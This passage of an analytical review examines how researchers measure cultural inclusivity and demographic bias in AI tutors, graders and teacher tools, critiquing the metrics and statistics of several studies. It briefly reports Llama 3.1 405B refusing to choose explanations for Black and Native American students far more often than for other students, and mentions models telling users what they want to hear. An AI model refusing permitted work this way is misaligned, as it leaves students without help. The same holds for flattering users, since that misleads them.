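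The percentages are also easy to misread, because $S$ isn't a percentage of answers or of cultures. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the baseline models as 13 percent culturally inclusive. With eight categories, an answer would get that score if 92 percent of its references belonged to one category and 8 percent to another.

The 94 percent probably arose because seven of the eight perspectives had about equal shares and the eighth was nearly empty. Seven equal shares and an empty eighth would give log 7 / log 8, which is 94 percent. The researchers report a share of about 14 percent for each of the eight, but those shares would add up to 112 percent. The nearly empty category is probably "Others", since the researchers suggest that the agents mostly referred to the cultures they represented.

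The researchers told agents to speak for particular cultures and then counted the references to those cultures. The result shows that designers can control the mix of perspectives in an answer, but not that the answers became more accurate or taught anyone more. The comparison also exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the multi-agent system used only GPT-4o, while the lower figures are averages that include much smaller models. GPT-4o also wrote the multi-agent answers, labeled their references and judged their tone, so an error in the model's portrayal of a culture could affect all three steps.

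Another problem is that the "Others" category combines less prominent cultures with references that aren't cultural. If GPT-4o put every passage of an explanation of photosynthesis in that category, the explanation would score 0, the same as an essay on ethics that discussed only European philosophers.

### An audit of the test questions

Schools and officials may choose a model partly because it ranks well on general tests, so the content of those tests matters too. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Each question is supposed to have a single, indisputable answer, and OpenAI selected questions that were difficult for its own models. Zahra and colleagues object mainly to people treating a high score as if the set represented all knowledge, which it was never meant to do.

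The rubric has six dimensions, each scored from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), so a question's "cultural responsiveness deficit" can be as high as 12 points. A program first scored every question by fixed rules. Two people then independently scored a sample of 52 questions and discussed their disagreements. The table gives their agreement after discussion as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. A negative value means agreement worse than chance. "Global South" refers broadly to the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

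| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average score | Questions above 0 | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western reference | Makes sense only within a Western framework | 0.15 | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| Evidentiary accessibility | Only English archives can supply the answer | 1.00 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Single truth | Demands exactly one answer | 0.29 | 24.0% | 0.94 |
| Individualist framing | An individual is the only actor | 0.07 | 6.7% | −0.24 |
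| Global South | Absent, or presented as a colonial creation | 0.08 | 7.9% | −0.40 |
| Oral knowledge | Only written archives can supply the answer | 0.18 | 12.9% | 0.76 |

The average deficit was 1.78 points out of 12. About 7 percent of the questions scored 4 or more, and the highest score was 7. Questions about politics averaged 2.03 and those about video games 1.28. Questions that asked for a date averaged 2.30, more than any other type.

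The program evidently did not apply the rubric as written. SimpleQA accepts only questions with one answer, yet 76 percent scored 0 for single truth, a score meant for questions that acknowledge variability. About 92 percent of the questions don't mention the Global South, which should earn 2 points, but 92 percent scored 0 on that dimension. The program seems to have looked for certain cues in the wording. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that scored the same 52 questions from the written rubric, matched the program only 37 percent of the time on Western reference and 25 percent on oral knowledge. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that the true average could be higher than 1.78. They also say the dimensions for individualist framing and the Global South need more work. Agreement between raters was negative on both, so neither is usable yet.

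### A score that never varies

Every question scored 1 for evidentiary accessibility, so this dimension adds one point to each total and doesn't change the ranking or the spread. Without it, the average deficit would be 0.78, and the 54.8 percent of questions that scored the minimum of 1 would have no deficit.

A measure can be informative even if it gives the same result for every item. If every exam in a school is in English, that is an important fact about the school, although it doesn't help compare the exams. Zahra and colleagues make this kind of argument, and they scored all 4,326 questions because a sample couldn't show that a result held for every question. They also found that 99 percent of the web links supplied with the questions led to English-language sources.

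But the links only show where the question writers looked, and students could find answers elsewhere. For example, one question asks when Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry became Speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly, and a Pakistani reader might well find the year in an Urdu book. Under the rubric, a score of 1 means that the sources are mainly English but alternatives exist, while a 2 means that there are no alternatives. The score therefore doesn't fully support the audit's claim that every question requires English-language archives.

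The human raters seem to have found differences that the program missed. Their alpha was 0.57, and alpha is undefined when all scores are the same, so they cannot both have given every question a 1. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the program on 98 percent of the sample. Because the program's score was always 1, this shows only that GPT-5.6-Terra gave a 1 to 51 of the 52 questions, though Zahra and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

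The constant also accounts for most of the gap in the audit's main comparison. To show that their rubric could recognize more inclusive questions, the researchers wrote 50 about subjects such as oral traditions, community knowledge and non-Western science. These averaged 0.64, which is 1.14 points below SimpleQA's 1.78. All 50 scored 0 for evidentiary accessibility, so that dimension supplies 1.00 of the 1.14. The standardized difference between the two sets, Cohen's d, is 1.01, which is large. Without the constant it would be about 0.12, small enough to be due to chance with only 50 questions on one side. The case for the rubric therefore depends on a score that was the same for every question within each set. Researchers could test the rubric properly by mixing questions from both sets and having people score them without knowing which set each came from.

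### One correct answer

The question about Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry scored 7, the highest deficit in SimpleQA. Zahra and colleagues attribute such scores to the kind of knowledge a question demands, in this case a single year from a written record, rather than to its topic. But the date of an election has only one correct answer, as does the boat problem from Kakdwip. A Pakistani history teacher might reasonably expect students to know the date, and removing the question would make a test that already has little about Pakistan even narrower.

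A single-answer question can be biased if it assumes an answer to something people dispute. SimpleQA asks in which year the municipality of Sonsón, in Colombia, was founded. This is a fair question about administrative history because it specifies the municipality, which has an official founding date. As a question about when the place began, it would leave out the people who lived there earlier. A test can also be biased in its selection of questions, even if each question is sound. A history exam made up entirely of European coronation dates would give a poor picture of the world even if all its answers were correct.

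### An even mix and a particular student

High entropy isn't always desirable, even when an answer should include several cultures. A good history of algebra would devote much of its space to mathematicians of the medieval Islamic world. The word "algebra" itself comes from the title of a ninth-century book by al-Khwarizmi, who worked in Baghdad. An answer that gave eight cultures equal space would score 1 but distort the history.

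The measure has even less to do with whether a lesson suits its students. The boat problem would score 0 if GPT-4o put all its cultural references under one heading. A worksheet with a line each about festivals in eight parts of the world could score 1 without giving the children in Kakdwip anything they could use to understand fractions. Pooling many answers can also mislead, because the pooled answers could look very diverse even if the model gave each student only one perspective, a different one for each student.

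In Suchdev and Lovato's data, the variety of references to money, measured as entropy, fell by about 0.9 bits when the models adapted problems into Urdu and Sindhi for students in Pakistan. This fall may be harmless, because children there mostly use one currency. The much larger fall for personal names is more concerning, since a real class has many names.

### What counting does well

The best argument for automated measures is that they can reveal patterns people would miss by reading a few texts. SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4 percent of the total. Zahra and colleagues found that 128 of them concern Colombia, and that 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. They traced all 117 to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, coverage of the Global South falls to 5.4 percent. A reviewer who saw the question about Sonsón would have no reason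 to object to it, and a map of the countries covered would make Colombia look well represented. The finding doesn't depend on the disputed rubric, and anyone can check it by searching the questions.

Their other simple count covers the languages used on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3 percent were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. There was one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The data are a few years old and the estimates of internet users are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap of 50 percentage points. A school that teaches in Hindi has little reason to think that the rankings reflect what its students need.

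Automated scoring also saves time. Eight models answering 175 questions in two versions produce 2,800 answers. Two people spending three minutes each on every answer would need 280 hours in total, and they would have to start again when a company updated its model. A program can repeat the count overnight. It also applies the same rules to every answer, whereas tired readers may not. A score of 26 percent may have no clear meaning by itself, but a sudden drop to 10 percent on the same questions would be worth investigating. Large samples also let researchers estimate their uncertainty. When Suchdev and Lovato repeatedly resampled their data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in variety lay entirely below zero, indicating a loss, in 19 of 21 combinations of model and language.

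Mushtaq and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o is a closed model, so other researchers may not be able to reproduce its labels later. Their questions are also all in English. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that models' answers to opinion surveys vary as much with irrelevant changes in a prompt's style as with the culture it specifies. Auditors should therefore word each question in several ways before attributing a difference to culture.

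*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about everyday life in which each option is already assigned to one or more countries. It collects 15 responses to each question and calculates the entropy of the countries they correspond to. This avoids the errors that can arise when a language model has to guess which culture a passage refers to, but the model being tested can't give an answer that isn't on the list.

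*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to improving these measures, although it doesn't measure culture. It compares math problems and essay feedback from six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with material written by people. Researchers can use the human material to judge what score to expect, which they can't do from an entropy of 94 percent alone. The study also measures variety again after replacing names and numbers with placeholders, so that changing "Sarah" to "Ananya" doesn't count as added variety. Asking the two strongest models for more diverse math problems appeared to make their wording more varied, but between 25 and 51 percent of that gain disappeared after the replacement.

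Tan and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 label what each problem asked students to do, and people who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88 percent of them. Straightforward calculation made up 49 percent of the human-written problems but 81 percent of the models'. When the researchers asked for more variety, the wording of the problems changed more than what they asked students to do. Straightforward calculation fell to 64 percent, but problems that asked students to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare.

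The same design could work for culture. Researchers could collect lessons that teachers in places like Kakdwip wrote for their own classes, hide the names, foods and currencies, and have a model label whether the mathematics uses anything the children know from home. Local people would check a sample of the labels. The teachers' lessons would be an imperfect standard, since Tan and colleagues found that human-written material also relies heavily on routine tasks. But researchers could use them to measure how often a teacher who knows the children goes beyond changing the names.

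## Tests that vary the student's identity or dialect

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model would have treated another student differently, which can't be learned by counting the perspectives in its answers. The auditor holds the task constant, changes one fact about the student, and compares the responses. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending out matching résumés under different names. AI systems are easier to test because the auditor can submit the same essay repeatedly.

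One pair of responses is weak evidence because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. An auditor needs to test many tasks and check that changing the student's description alters the responses more than rerunning the same prompt does.

The auditor also has to decide how to tell the model who the student is. A plain label, such as "The student is Hispanic", makes it clear what the model reacted to, but few teachers would type that. A name is more realistic, but it may suggest gender, ethnicity, religion and social class at once. Dialect is part of the student's own work, but it is hard to change the dialect of an answer without changing anything else.

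### Comments on 600 essays

*Marked Pedagogies*, by Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University, used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a hill on Mars that looks like a face is a natural landform. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages in each essay. The baseline prompt gave no information about the writer. Twelve other versions each added one sentence describing the student, for example as Black, White, female, unmotivated or an English language learner. The four models produced 31,200 sets of comments.

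The researchers then looked for words that were more common under one description than under its opposite. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian with White, female with male, and low achievement and low motivation with high. English learners and students with learning disabilities had no opposite, so the comparison was with the baseline. For each word $w$, the measure was a log-odds ratio, which in simplified form is

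$$\delta_w=\log\frac{a_w}{A-a_w}-\log\frac{b_w}{B-b_w},\qquad z_w\approx\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{1/a_w+1/b_w}}$$

Here $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the number of times the word appears in each set of comments, and $A$ and $B$ are the total number of words in each set. The full version also adds a small amount to each count, based on how common the word is in both sets combined, which makes the estimates for rare words more stable.

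If each set has 100,000 words and "powerful" appears 90 times in one and 30 in the other, $\delta$ is about 1.1 and $z$ is about 5.2, far more than chance would explain. If the counts were 3 and 1, $\delta$ would be the same but $z$ only 0.95. The researchers kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96. They removed words about the essay topics, required each remaining word to stand out in more than one model, and kept the top 20 for each description.

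When the prompt described the writer as Black rather than White, the comments used "great", "excellent", "powerful", "experience" and "systemic" more often, and "evidence", "claim", "unclear" and "grammar" less often. Some GPT-3.5-turbo comments addressed these writers as "young Black leaders". Comments to Hispanic writers used words such as "family", "cultural", "English" and "vocabulary", and one from GPT-4o suggested that the writer mention "family responsibilities" as a reason not to do community service. Another GPT-4o comment told an Asian writer to capitalize "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". White writers got more comments about evidence and structure, and more advice to avoid the first person.

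The models' feedback was warmer for female writers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5-turbo referred to "girls like us". Feedback to male writers focused more on evidence and reasoning. Feedback to English learners used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe" more often, and "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists suggest this, but the method counts words rather than criticisms, so someone would have to label each comment to establish how much criticism the models withheld. The paper also concludes that the models assumed Black students had limited English, but "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" were all less common in comments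 for Black writers than for White ones. The claim fits the comments for Hispanic writers much better.

### How concentrated the language was

The researchers also measured how much of the feedback consisted of these distinctive words. For a description $s$ and a set of comments $F$, the concentration is

$$C_s(F)=100\times\frac{\text{number of words in } F \text{ that are among the 20 for } s}{\text{number of words in } F}$$

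Both counts leave out very common words, such as "the", and words about the essay topics. The changes below are in percentage points, adjusted for the essay's score and the real writer's characteristics. Each row uses its own list of 20 words.

| Description | Baseline | Change with the description | Change with its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.037% | +1.872 | +0.352 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.705% | +2.010 | +0.312 (White) |
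| Asian | 2.449% | +1.435 | +0.323 (White) |
| Female | 6.079% | +0.575 | −0.351 (male) |
| English learner | 4.911% | +3.829 | None |
| Learning disability | 3.263% | +3.334 | None |
| Low achievement | 10.609% | +2.366 | −4.251 (high) |
| Unmotivated | 5.799% | +4.260 | +0.964 (motivated) |

Describing the writer as Black nearly tripled the share of words in the feedback associated with that description, from about one in 96 to one in 34. This was the largest proportional rise, although these words remained a small part of the feedback. Describing the writer as White also raised their share slightly. Apparently, any mention of race leads the models to write a little more about identity, but the effect is much larger when the writer is described as Black.

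The size of these increases is more informative than their existence, because the method guaranteed an increase. The researchers chose the 20 words for being more common in the "Black" comments than in the "White" ones, then measured their concentration in the same comments. It would have been fairer to choose the words from comments on half the essays and measure them in comments on the other half.

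The lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each essay topic, only 24 to 38 percent of the top words for these descriptions were the same for both topics, compared with 63 to 72 percent for learning needs and motivation. They attribute part of the difference to near-synonyms, which the count treated as different words. Even so, a school can't assume that the same words would stand out in comments on a lab report.

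When the prompt didn't describe the student, the feedback still wasn't neutral; the models treated the writer more like a low achiever than a high achiever. Words typical of comments to low achievers made up 10.6 percent of this baseline feedback, compared with about 13 percent when the prompt described a low achiever and 6.4 percent when it described a high achiever. In an interview with The Hechinger Report, Tan called the default feedback rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

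### Whole conversations with a tutor

Unlike feedback on a single essay, tutoring offers many chances to help or give up on a student. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) audited entire conversations in which five models tutored a simulated student through 907 questions in mathematics, 500 in physics and 500 in chemistry. The tutors were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, GPT-5-mini, and TutorRL-7B, a version of the Qwen model with further training in tutoring. To save money, the study used GPT-5-mini on only 30 percent of the questions.

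Llama-3.1-8B always played the student, with instructions to act unmotivated, struggle, make mistakes and ask for the answer. In the main test, only the tutor's prompt changed, describing the student in one of nine ways: female or male; native-born or immigrant; with English or another language as a first language; or from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. A conversation ended when the tutor revealed or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns.

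Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each of the tutor's turns on five yes-or-no points:

- whether the tutor recognized the student's mistake;
- whether it gave away part of the answer;
- whether it asked a specific question that led to the next step;
- whether it left the student with something definite to do;
- whether it softened its correction.

To check the judge, three researchers independently labeled 180 turns. They agreed with one another at 0.81 to 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the judge agreed with them at 0.79 to 1.00. The judge sometimes gave credit wrongly. In a chemistry conversation, it credited the tutor with a guiding question even though the tutor asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and immediately gave the reason. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors affect all groups equally, which is likely unless a tutor answers its own questions more often for some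 students than for others.

For each question, the researchers compared the tutor's scores in two conversations, one for each description. This pairing ensures that hard questions don't count against one group. They tested the differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction. If $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks of the differences in one group's favor, and $W^-$ is the sum for the other group, the rank-biserial effect size is

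$$r=\frac{W^+-W^-}{W^++W^-}$$

Suppose a tutor recognizes mistakes more often for native-born students on three questions, by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and more often for immigrants on one, by 0.2. Ranked by size, the differences favoring native-born students have ranks 1, 3 and 4, which sum to 8, and the one favoring immigrants has rank 2, so $r$ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. An $r$ of 0 means the two sums are equal, and 1 means all the differences favor the same group. The researchers treated 0.10 as large enough to matter, which corresponds to a 55–45 split of the ranks. $r$ measures how consistently the differences favor one group, not their size. It also leaves out questions on which both groups got the same score, so a tutor that treated the groups identically on almost every question could still have a high $r$ because of the few exceptions.

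### Larger gaps for language, mostly in one model

Zhao and colleagues conclude that information about first language and immigration produced larger gaps than information about gender or family income. The table shows their results for the five judged behaviors, averaged over the three subjects without regard to the direction of each gap.

| Tutor | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration |
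|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The largest single gaps support their conclusion. In physics, DeepSeek-R1-70B had an average gap of 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, and GPT-5-mini had 0.21 for first language. But across all five tutors, the gap for immigration was no larger than the gap for income. Without DeepSeek-R1-70B, the averages for first language and income would both be about 0.11. The evidence that some tutors react to a student's first language is therefore stronger than the evidence that tutors in general react more to first language than to income.

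The gaps also didn't consistently favor one group. DeepSeek-R1-70B asked more guiding questions for one language group in chemistry and for the other in physics. A school couldn't correct for this by giving one group extra help, because the direction of the gap would depend on the subject.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. The averages ignore the direction of each difference, so random differences raise them instead of canceling out. If two groups' scores differ at random on $n$ questions, the average size of $r$ is about $0.92/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.03 for 907 questions, 0.075 for the 150 that GPT-5-mini answered in physics, and 0.13 if its scores differed on only 50 of those. So the 0.10 threshold is too low for some of these comparisons, and GPT-5-mini may look less fair partly because it answered fewer questions.

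The confidence intervals published by Zhao and colleagues look wrong. The researchers say they calculated them by repeatedly resampling the questions, which should give narrower intervals for larger samples. But the intervals in their detailed tables depend only on the effect. They extend 0.10 plus four-tenths of the effect on either side of it, up to a maximum of 0.28. For example, an effect of 0.036 has the interval −0.079 to 0.150 both for GPT-5-mini on 272 mathematics questions and for TutorRL-7B on 500 physics questions. Unless the researchers can explain this, the intervals aren't a reliable way to separate real gaps from chance.

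### What training in tutoring changed

TutorRL-7B's developers made it by training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good tutoring. Comparing the two models shows how this training changed the gaps. The first-language gap grew in all three subjects, for example from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics. The gaps for income and immigration shrank in all three. In physics, the gap in how gently the tutor corrected students fell from 0.29 to 0.16, but the gap in recognizing their mistakes rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

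Zhao and colleagues fairly describe this as redistributing bias rather than removing it, although the average over all subjects and descriptions fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. Training a model to be a better tutor doesn't necessarily make it treat students more equally. The more capable models didn't do better either, and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers consider the weakest tutor, had the smallest gaps overall in this test.

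Zhao and colleagues also gave the student and the tutor conflicting information about the student's gender, for example by telling the simulated student that it was female and the tutor that the student was male. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger when the information conflicted. With Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.24. They take this as evidence that the tutors' assumptions are a major source of bias. But if only the tutor's information mattered, the gap should be about the same size whether or not the student's prompt matched it. The larger gaps suggest that the simulated student also behaved differently when it was assigned a gender, which complicates the comparison.

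### Choosing an explanation

A tutor can also treat students differently before the conversation starts, by choosing easier material for some of them. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave models explanations of the same subject at three or five levels of difficulty and asked them to pick the best one for, say, a low-income student. Separately, they had the models write the explanation themselves, then used formulas to estimate the American school grade needed to read it. They used 27 descriptions of students and nine models, and did most of the work with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

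The differences were statistically significant in nearly every category, and were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. This is compatible with the strong effect of race in *Marked Pedagogies*, since a model can give two students equally difficult texts and still write to them very differently.

The ranking of the categories is less certain than the differences themselves. Weissburg and colleagues' main score is the average distance between each group and the mean for its category, measured in standard deviations. According to their formula, the standard deviation comes from the group averages within that category, so a category with two groups would get the same score whether the two groups' explanations differed by one school grade or ten.

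The direction of the bias changed with the task. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it chose easier ones for female students than for male students, and harder ones for disabled students than for nondisabled students. Both patterns reversed when it wrote the explanations. So an audit of a tool that selects readings can't replace an audit of one that writes them, even if both use the same model. But Weissburg and colleagues found no evidence that the subject of the news articles affected the choices, and the patterns were similar for mathematics problems.

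Some of the written explanations contained obvious stereotypes. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by having children swap apples and oranges, and assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. All the models often replied in Spanish to a Hispanic student, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90 percent of the time for Black and Native American students, and less than 20 percent of the time for every other group. Its developers may have trained it to avoid racial stereotyping, but a student who got no explanation would benefit little from that.

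### Names and tools already in schools

Teachers are much more likely to enter a name than a racial label. When Tan, Phalen and Demszky replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, Black names raised the concentration of the words for Black writers. But names had smaller and less consistent effects than labels, and their effects were often hard to distinguish from noise.

Zhao and colleagues used the names Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. The average gap was about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. For most tutors, it was largest when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Llama-3.1-8B, the most consistent tutor when the prompt described the student directly, had the largest gap with names, 0.21 in physics. Because each group had only one name, it is impossible to tell whether a gap came from the group or the particular name. Wei is a Chinese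 name and Ji-Yoon a Korean one, so comparing them changes nationality as well as gender.

A student's writing can contain similar cues. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) examined feedback on texts with signs of the writer's gender. Texts with female-associated cues got more personal and emotional feedback, which agrees with *Marked Pedagogies*. They also got more directive feedback, but *Marked Pedagogies* gives less support for this finding, because "consider" and "may" were more typical of comments to female writers and "try" and "explain" of comments to male writers.

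The best-known test of commercial tools varied the student's name. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a moderate risk overall. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the reviewers asked two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, 100 times for a behavior plan for a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively, changing only the student's name. Fifty of the names were typical of White Americans and 50 of Black Americans, with equal numbers of male and female names.

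The reviewers found that the plans for students with Black-associated names were more punitive. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement of desired behavior. Kareem's plan didn't mention positive reinforcement. Chalkbeat quotes these examples but gives no figures for how often the plans differed, and three plans could easily vary by chance. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney said that the problem became apparent only across a large sample. A teacher who wrote one plan at a time would therefore be unlikely to notice it.

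Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, but Google turned off its shortcut for generating such plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already told teachers not to enter students' names. Outside researchers could settle the disagreement fairly easily if they had the 100 plans and the scoring method. In its guide *AI Teacher Assistants*, Common Sense Media advises teachers not to use AI for behavior plans at all, partly because a good plan draws on many sources over a long period.

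A company can also change the model behind a product without renaming the product, so a district that relies on an audit needs to know which model the tutor was using at the time. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* by auditing one tutor with several underlying models. Zhao and colleagues cite their work as evidence of demographic bias in a commercial tutor already in use.

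### Dialect in mathematics answers

Dialect is probably the most practical cue to test, because students reveal it whenever they write as they speak. African American English has its own grammatical rules. For instance, "she be busy" means she is usually busy, while "she busy" means she is busy now. A grader that doesn't account for this rule may treat the first sentence as a mistake.

In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o marked students down for nonstandard English. They took 394 written answers from ASSISTments, an American online learning platform. All came from schools with many African American students, and each contained one of four nonstandard features, such as a double negative or the habitual "be". A trained researcher rewrote only that feature in standard English, changing "Because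 you is adding 200" to "Because you are adding 200", for example. GPT-4o then scored both versions from 0 to 4.

It scored both almost the same, with averages of 1.36 for the original answers and 1.39 for the standardized ones, and the reported difference was not significant (p = 0.713). The confidence interval ran from a penalty of 0.13 points to an advantage of 0.09. Siedahmed and colleagues note that losing 0.2 points on every problem could lower a student's grade by half a letter. The interval rules out an average penalty that large for a single feature, though a smaller one remains possible.

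This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Many of the rewritten answers still contained spelling mistakes and other features of the dialect, so GPT-4o was often comparing one nonstandard answer with another. The rewriting also changed the meaning of at least one answer. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than" 12 dollars, meaning that nobody can pay more, but the supposedly equivalent version said that anyone could pay more. The researchers also couldn't say much separately about the habitual "be", the feature that models seem most likely to misread, because they had only 52 examples of it.

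They then tried a prompt that described the four features and told GPT-4o not to penalize them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardized ones, but the new prompt also had an easier rubric. The ordinary prompt required "complete explanation or justification" for a 4, while the new one required only complete and correct work. Since the questions asked students to explain their reasoning, this change could account for much of the rise in both groups, so the rise is not clear evidence that the instruction removed a hidden bias. The original answers gained 0.08 points more than the standardized ones, which might be an effect of the instruction, but none of the researchers' four tests covered that difference.

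In its own trial, the tutoring organization UPchieve similarly found no statistically significant racial bias in AI-generated scores (*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*). It remained cautious because the models were unreliable in other ways. For instance, their scores changed with the wording of the prompt, and they tended to give answers that users wanted to hear.

Mathematics may be easier to grade fairly across dialects than essays are, because the grader can largely ignore grammar. Many essay rubrics give points for grammar, so the school first has to decide whether a dialect feature counts as an error. Siedahmed and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which GPT-4 marked essays down for features of African American English, although slightly less than human readers did. Telling the model about the dialect reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it.

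### Old models, invented students and American categories

Most of these audits tested models from 2024 or earlier. The most recent model tested was GPT-5-mini, and developers have since released newer ones. Tan, Phalen and Demszky argue that larger or better-designed models won't solve the problem on their own, and cite evidence that such biases have persisted from one generation to the next. Only repeating the tests can show whether current models have the same biases. Zhao and colleagues have released their questions, prompts and code, so rerunning their audit on a current model would mostly take computing time. A repeat should include many names for each group, and pairs of conversations with identical prompts to measure how much the tutor's responses vary by chance.

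The prompts also make the student's identity unusually prominent. If a prompt describes a writer only as Hispanic, the model has nothing else to personalize with. A tutor with months of a student's work might rely less on the label, though Weissburg and colleagues point out that a biased first impression could still delay good teaching. Such labels could also appear in real use, since software can insert them from a school record even though teachers may never type them.

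Simulated students make large audits possible and spare real children from biased tutoring. But the student in EduFair-Bench followed a script to act unmotivated, and a blunt correction couldn't discourage it. Zhao and colleagues say researchers should check the patterns with real learners before drawing strong conclusions about classrooms.

Most of the tests vary one category at a time, so the results for girls, immigrants and low-income students can't be added together to predict how a tutor would treat a low-income immigrant girl. Nearly all the categories also come from the United States or make most sense there. An audit for Kakdwip would need different ones. It might vary the child's religion or caste, or whether the family owns a fishing boat or works on someone else's, and compare answers in standard Bengali with answers in the children's local speech. Someone who knows the town would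 have to choose the categories, because an outsider might not know which differences affect how people there treat a child.

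## Whether adapted teaching helps students learn

To test Gay's claim that students learn more from lessons set within their own experience, researchers have to measure what students can do after the lesson. Audits can show that a model gives two students different feedback, and expert ratings can show that one lesson draws on more local knowledge than another, but neither shows which student learned more.

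### Confidence, liking, engagement and learning

Studies of adapted teaching measure at least four outcomes, which people often confuse. Suppose the teacher in Kakdwip replaces the brownie problem with the boat problem. The teacher may feel more confident about adapting lessons. The children may say they like the new problem better. They may also become more engaged, meaning they come to school more often or keep working on a hard problem for longer. The fourth possible outcome, and the only one that counts as tested learning, is that the children are better at taking a fraction of a remainder a month later.

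Any of these outcomes can improve without the others. *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance* (Dee and Penner, 2017) describes an earlier study of 65 eighth graders in a mostly Black school, where one of two classes took a course in "Emancipatory Education". Its students became more motivated and felt more connected to school, but their achievement did not improve. With only two classes, the study is weak evidence about the course, but it shows why the outcomes need separate names.

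The strongest studies of culturally relevant teaching measured school grades, which reflect both engagement and tested learning. Grades usually depend on homework and participation as well as tests, so a student who starts handing in work can get better grades without knowing much more.

### An ethnic studies course in San Francisco

Dee and Penner's study followed 1,405 ninth graders between 2011 and 2014 at three San Francisco high schools that were piloting a year-long ethnic studies course. The course covered subjects such as the genocide of American Indians in California, the portrayal of minorities in the media, and labor organizing among African American and Filipino American workers. Students also explored their family histories and designed service projects for their communities. About 60 percent of the sample was of Asian descent, 23 percent was Hispanic and 6 percent was Black.

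The schools automatically enrolled students whose eighth-grade grade point average (GPA) was below 2.0, a C average. These students could opt out, and others could opt in. The cutoff made a regression discontinuity design possible, in which researchers compare people just on either side of a threshold. A student with a GPA of 1.95 is probably much like one with 2.05, except that the first is more likely to take the course. In simplified form, the model is

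$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf{1}(G_i<2.0)+f(G_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is a student's ninth-grade result, $G_i$ is the student's eighth-grade GPA, and $f(G_i)$ is the usual relationship between the two. The term $\mathbf{1}(G_i<2.0)$ is 1 for students below the cutoff and 0 for everyone else, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. $\beta$ is therefore the sudden jump in results at the cutoff.

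That jump is the effect of being assigned to the course. Because some students did not follow their assignment, being below the cutoff raised the chance of taking the course by only about 27 percentage points. To estimate the effect of taking the course, Dee and Penner divided each jump by 0.273. For GPA, this gives 0.387 / 0.273, or about 1.4.

| Ninth-grade result | Effect of assignment | Effect of taking the course |
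|---|---|---|
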